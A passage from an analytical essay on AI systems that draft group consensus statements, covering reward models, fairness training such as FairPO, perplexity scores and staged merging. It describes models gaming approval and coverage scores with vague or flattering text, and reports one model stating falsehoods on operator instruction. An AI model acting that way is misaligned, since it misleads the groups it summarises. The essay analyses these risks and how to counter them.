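The essay replies that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that developers could prompt the system to describe disagreement. But a new prompt would change only what the generative model writes. The reward model, trained on people's rankings of statements of agreement, would still select among the drafts. If people tend to prefer reading that they agree,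 an honest account of a deadlock would lose the simulated election. A developer would also have to retrain the reward model, or let members choose between the two kinds of statement.

### Members who never talk to each other

The participants wrote only to the AI, never to one another. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra doubts that this counts as deliberation, because people build trust and understand each other's values partly through friction. The study also didn't measure whether participants came to respect each other more. Palomo Hernández adds that the system treats preferences as fixed before the discussion. But participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 percent of rounds, which is evidence against that last point, although they never had to defend a position to anyone who disagreed.

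Tessler and colleagues respond that privacy lets people say what they really think, and that participants reported learning about other views and almost never feeling unwanted pressure to adopt one. They accept that trust and empathy may suffer, and say it is an open question whether a group needs them to carry out what it has agreed.

The experiments can't settle this because no group had a conversation, and the comparison groups only read and rated each other's opinions. This matters more for a board than for strangers online, since board members have to keep working together after the vote. They could write their opinions privately, use the AI to draft a statement, and then discuss the draft in person.

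### Errors that fall on the same people

The simulated election depends on guesses about how people would vote. Suppose seven of the twelve board members would prefer draft B to draft A. If the reward model is right about ten members but wrongly predicts that two reserve supporters prefer A, A wins 7–5. The members vote later, but they can't correct the mistake if nobody shows them B.

According to the essay, a model may be more likely to misjudge people from underrepresented groups, people who write in non-standard English and people who struggle to express their views. The simulation could then predict votes least accurately for the people with the least influence in a meeting. Tessler and colleagues propose showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, asking a member for more information when the model is unsure, and counting votes in a way that allows for uncertainty.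 These ideas are sensible, but the 2024 experiments didn't test them. Showing each member only the predictions about them would also protect their privacy.

A small board could do without predictions. Sixteen drafts of the usual length come to about 2,000 words, so twelve members could read and rank them all. In a larger consultation, the developer should report the reward model's accuracy separately for each camp and for less fluent writers, because a good average can hide poor accuracy for a few people.

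### What else a developer could reward

A developer who wants fidelity could reward something other than approval, though a model could score well on any of the following measures without being faithful. One is recognition, where each participant is asked whether the text states their own view correctly. A reserve supporter can recognise their view in a summary and still disagree with its conclusion. Another is coverage, which measures how much of each camp's or each member's contribution appears. A third is consistency under the swap test, which has two members exchange views and checks that only the names in the summary change.

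| What training rewards | What it helps prevent | How a model could get a high score anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Statements that members will reject | Write something vague or flattering |
| Recognition by each participant | Misstatements that the participant can see | Restate each person's view more eloquently than they did |
| Coverage of minority views | Dropping small camps | Use sentences general enough to fit everyone |
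| Consistency under the swap test | Favouring a speaker because of who they are | Leave out the same awkward facts whoever raises them |

The swap test can't be the only score, because an empty page would pass it perfectly. Recognition is flawed in a subtler way, because a summary could describe each member's position accurately, omit the landlord's plan to sell, and still satisfy every member except the one who raised it.

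Adding the scores together doesn't solve this, because a high score on one measure can make up for a failure on another. Suppose a fluent draft gets 0.95 for approval, 0.90 for recognition, 0.30 for coverage and 0.95 on the swap test. Its average is 0.78. A more careful draft with 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80 averages only 0.76, so it ranks lower. Requiring at least 0.6 on every measure would rule out the fluent draft.

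For a summary, it makes sense to set minimum scores for coverage and the swap test, require a source for every sentence, and then choose the draft in which the least satisfied member best recognises their own view. Approval can play a larger part in training a model to write joint statements, since their purpose is to win members' support.

Developers should be particularly careful with satisfaction ratings. In the charity experiments, people praised the facilitator for including everyone, even though participation was no more equal. A model trained on such praise would learn to thank members by name and tell them their points were valuable, because those habits are easy and raise ratings. The training wouldn't reward it for noticing that someone hadn't spoken. Raters also can't penalise an omission they don't know about. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* calls for evaluations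 that assess the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. A developer could start by measuring participation from the transcript and showing raters a list of omitted points before they score a summary.

### Training for fair coverage

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) is the clearest recent attempt to train for coverage. Its method, FairPO, estimates how well a summary covers each source document by checking how far the document supports each sentence of the summary. For each camp, it subtracts the average coverage of all documents from the average coverage of that camp's documents. The summary's imbalance is the average size of these differences.

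Suppose the average coverage of a remark is 0.5 for the board's site supporters, 0.4 for the pay supporters and 0.2 for the reserve supporters. The average over all twelve members is 0.39. The three groups differ from that average by +0.11, +0.01 and −0.19, so the imbalance is about 0.10.

FairPO creates training examples by writing one summary of all the documents, another after removing some documents from the camp that the first summary overrepresented, and a third after removing some from the camp it underrepresented. It then trains the model to imitate the most balanced of the three and avoid the least balanced. FairPO also gives more weight to examples that correct a lean across many summaries, such as favouring positive reviews.

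Li and colleagues tested the method on three small models, using product reviews and two sets of tweets.

| Model | Imbalance within a summary, before and after | Lean across many summaries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.14 → 4.53 | 1.30 → 0.50 |
| Mistral | 5.12 → 4.04 | 1.57 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.11 → 4.15 | 1.35 → 0.46 |

Training cut the overall lean across many summaries by 62 to 73 percent, but it cut the imbalance within a typical summary by only 12 to 21 percent. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over many summaries. The first result should matter to a developer with thousands of customers, but the second is more relevant to the board, which gets one summary of its meeting.

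People compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and a standard training method's fairer in 9. The summaries were all of product reviews, which are easier to judge than a board's argument. Prompting the models to be fair also reduced imbalance somewhat, but an AI judge found that it made the summaries much worse for two of the three models.

The coverage score doesn't penalize vague summaries, and this weakness would matter more under heavier training. Every member's remarks probably support the sentence "Members care about the charity's future", so a summary made of such sentences would look perfectly balanced. A summary that covered nobody would also have an imbalance of zero. A developer would need to require a minimum level of coverage and reward specific claims.

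### Scores that a model can satisfy too easily

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to help the least satisfied member while the model is writing, without further training. They represent each member by a language model that has read the member's opinion. If that model gives the words of a statement $X$ an average log-probability of $\bar{L}_i(X)$, the member's score is

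$$\text{PPL}_i(X) = e^{-\bar{L}_i(X)}.$$

This is called perplexity, and a low value means that, according to the model, the statement is a natural thing for that member to say. The system searches for wording that minimizes the highest perplexity in the group. The best version averaged 2.87 on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, compared with 15.69 for the Habermas Machine.

That improvement may be overstated, because the search optimised the same score that the researchers used to compare the systems. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote and judged the new statements, whereas a different model had written the Habermas Machine's. Blair and Larson tested how well this kind of score predicts people's ratings, using 42 people's opinions on abortion, and describe the correlation as still somewhat low. The score may also favour blandness, because predictable, conventional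 sentences tend to have low perplexity. To reduce this, the system looks several words ahead, since choosing one word at a time can favour noncommittal wording. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

Gudiño-Rosero instead uses software agents that represent lawmakers. The agents rate a draft statement for their party, and the system then combines the ratings within groups of lawmakers who hold similar positions. This shows whether the statement covers the party's internal differences, which an overall average could hide. But the method has the problems of clustering, and the lawmakers would still need to confirm the ratings because they come from the agents.

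### Whether the training carries over

A board will rarely discuss anything that appeared in a model's training data, but the evidence from the Habermas Machine and its predecessor is encouraging about new topics. Bakker and colleagues left whole subjects out of the predecessor's training. Group members preferred the AI's best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65 percent of the time on familiar subjects and 59.5 percent of the time on new ones. Training for the 2024 Habermas Machine also left out 12 topics, and the system worked about as well with a representative UK sample as with online volunteers.

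By contrast, DeliberationBank's trained judge did much worse on new questions. It was trained on only ten questions and the Habermas Machine on 1,630, so the variety of training topics probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues trained and tested FairPO on one kind of text at a time, and leave it to future work to test whether a model trained on product reviews would also treat political opinions fairly.

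A change of topic is also the easiest kind of change for a trained model to handle. The Habermas Machine's questions were about British public policy, and the researchers had removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The participants were strangers with little at stake. No experiment has shown that the training would still work if the chief executive wanted a particular result, or if members exaggerated their opinions to move the statement toward their own view. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people being sincere.

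Better behaviour on one task does not guarantee better behaviour on another. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, improved on Anthropic's even-handedness test but was more willing than other recent Claude models to state low-harm falsehoods when an operator told it to. A developer who trains for even-handedness should therefore test the model on long group transcripts, with instructions from a convenor who has a stake in the outcome.

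### Checking a summary of a thousand opinions

In a large consultation, nobody can easily tell whether a statement reflects a thousand opinions or includes some the model invented. If raters can't tell either, training will reward statements that look faithful even when they aren't.

Another model can criticise the draft. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. For a consultation, the critic should search the original opinions for claims that the draft omits or weakens, and quote them so that a person can check. A critic built on the same model as the writer may overlook the same things, so a different model is safer.

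The essay's other proposal is to merge statements from small groups in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The AI would draft a statement for each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters' statements into one. Residents could check the statement from their own table, and anyone could follow how it changed at the next stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a thousand people.

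Merging in stages also gives whoever assigns the seats a lot of power. If each stage follows its majority, six residents can decide a table's statement, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final one. With the right seating, $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ of the thousand residents could determine the result.

Random seating would make that very unlikely, but it would create a different problem for minorities. If 100 residents share a worry about flooding, each table will have about one of them. Each table may drop the worry as one person's view, and it would disappear at the first stage even though a tenth of the residents hold it, enough to fill ten tables.

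Each table should therefore submit, with its statement, a list of reasons and the number of people who gave each one. If a hundred tables each report about one person worried about flooding, the counts will add up to about 100 residents. The convenor can also repeat the process with a different random seating. If flooding appears in only one of the two final statements, whether the council heard about it depended on the seating.
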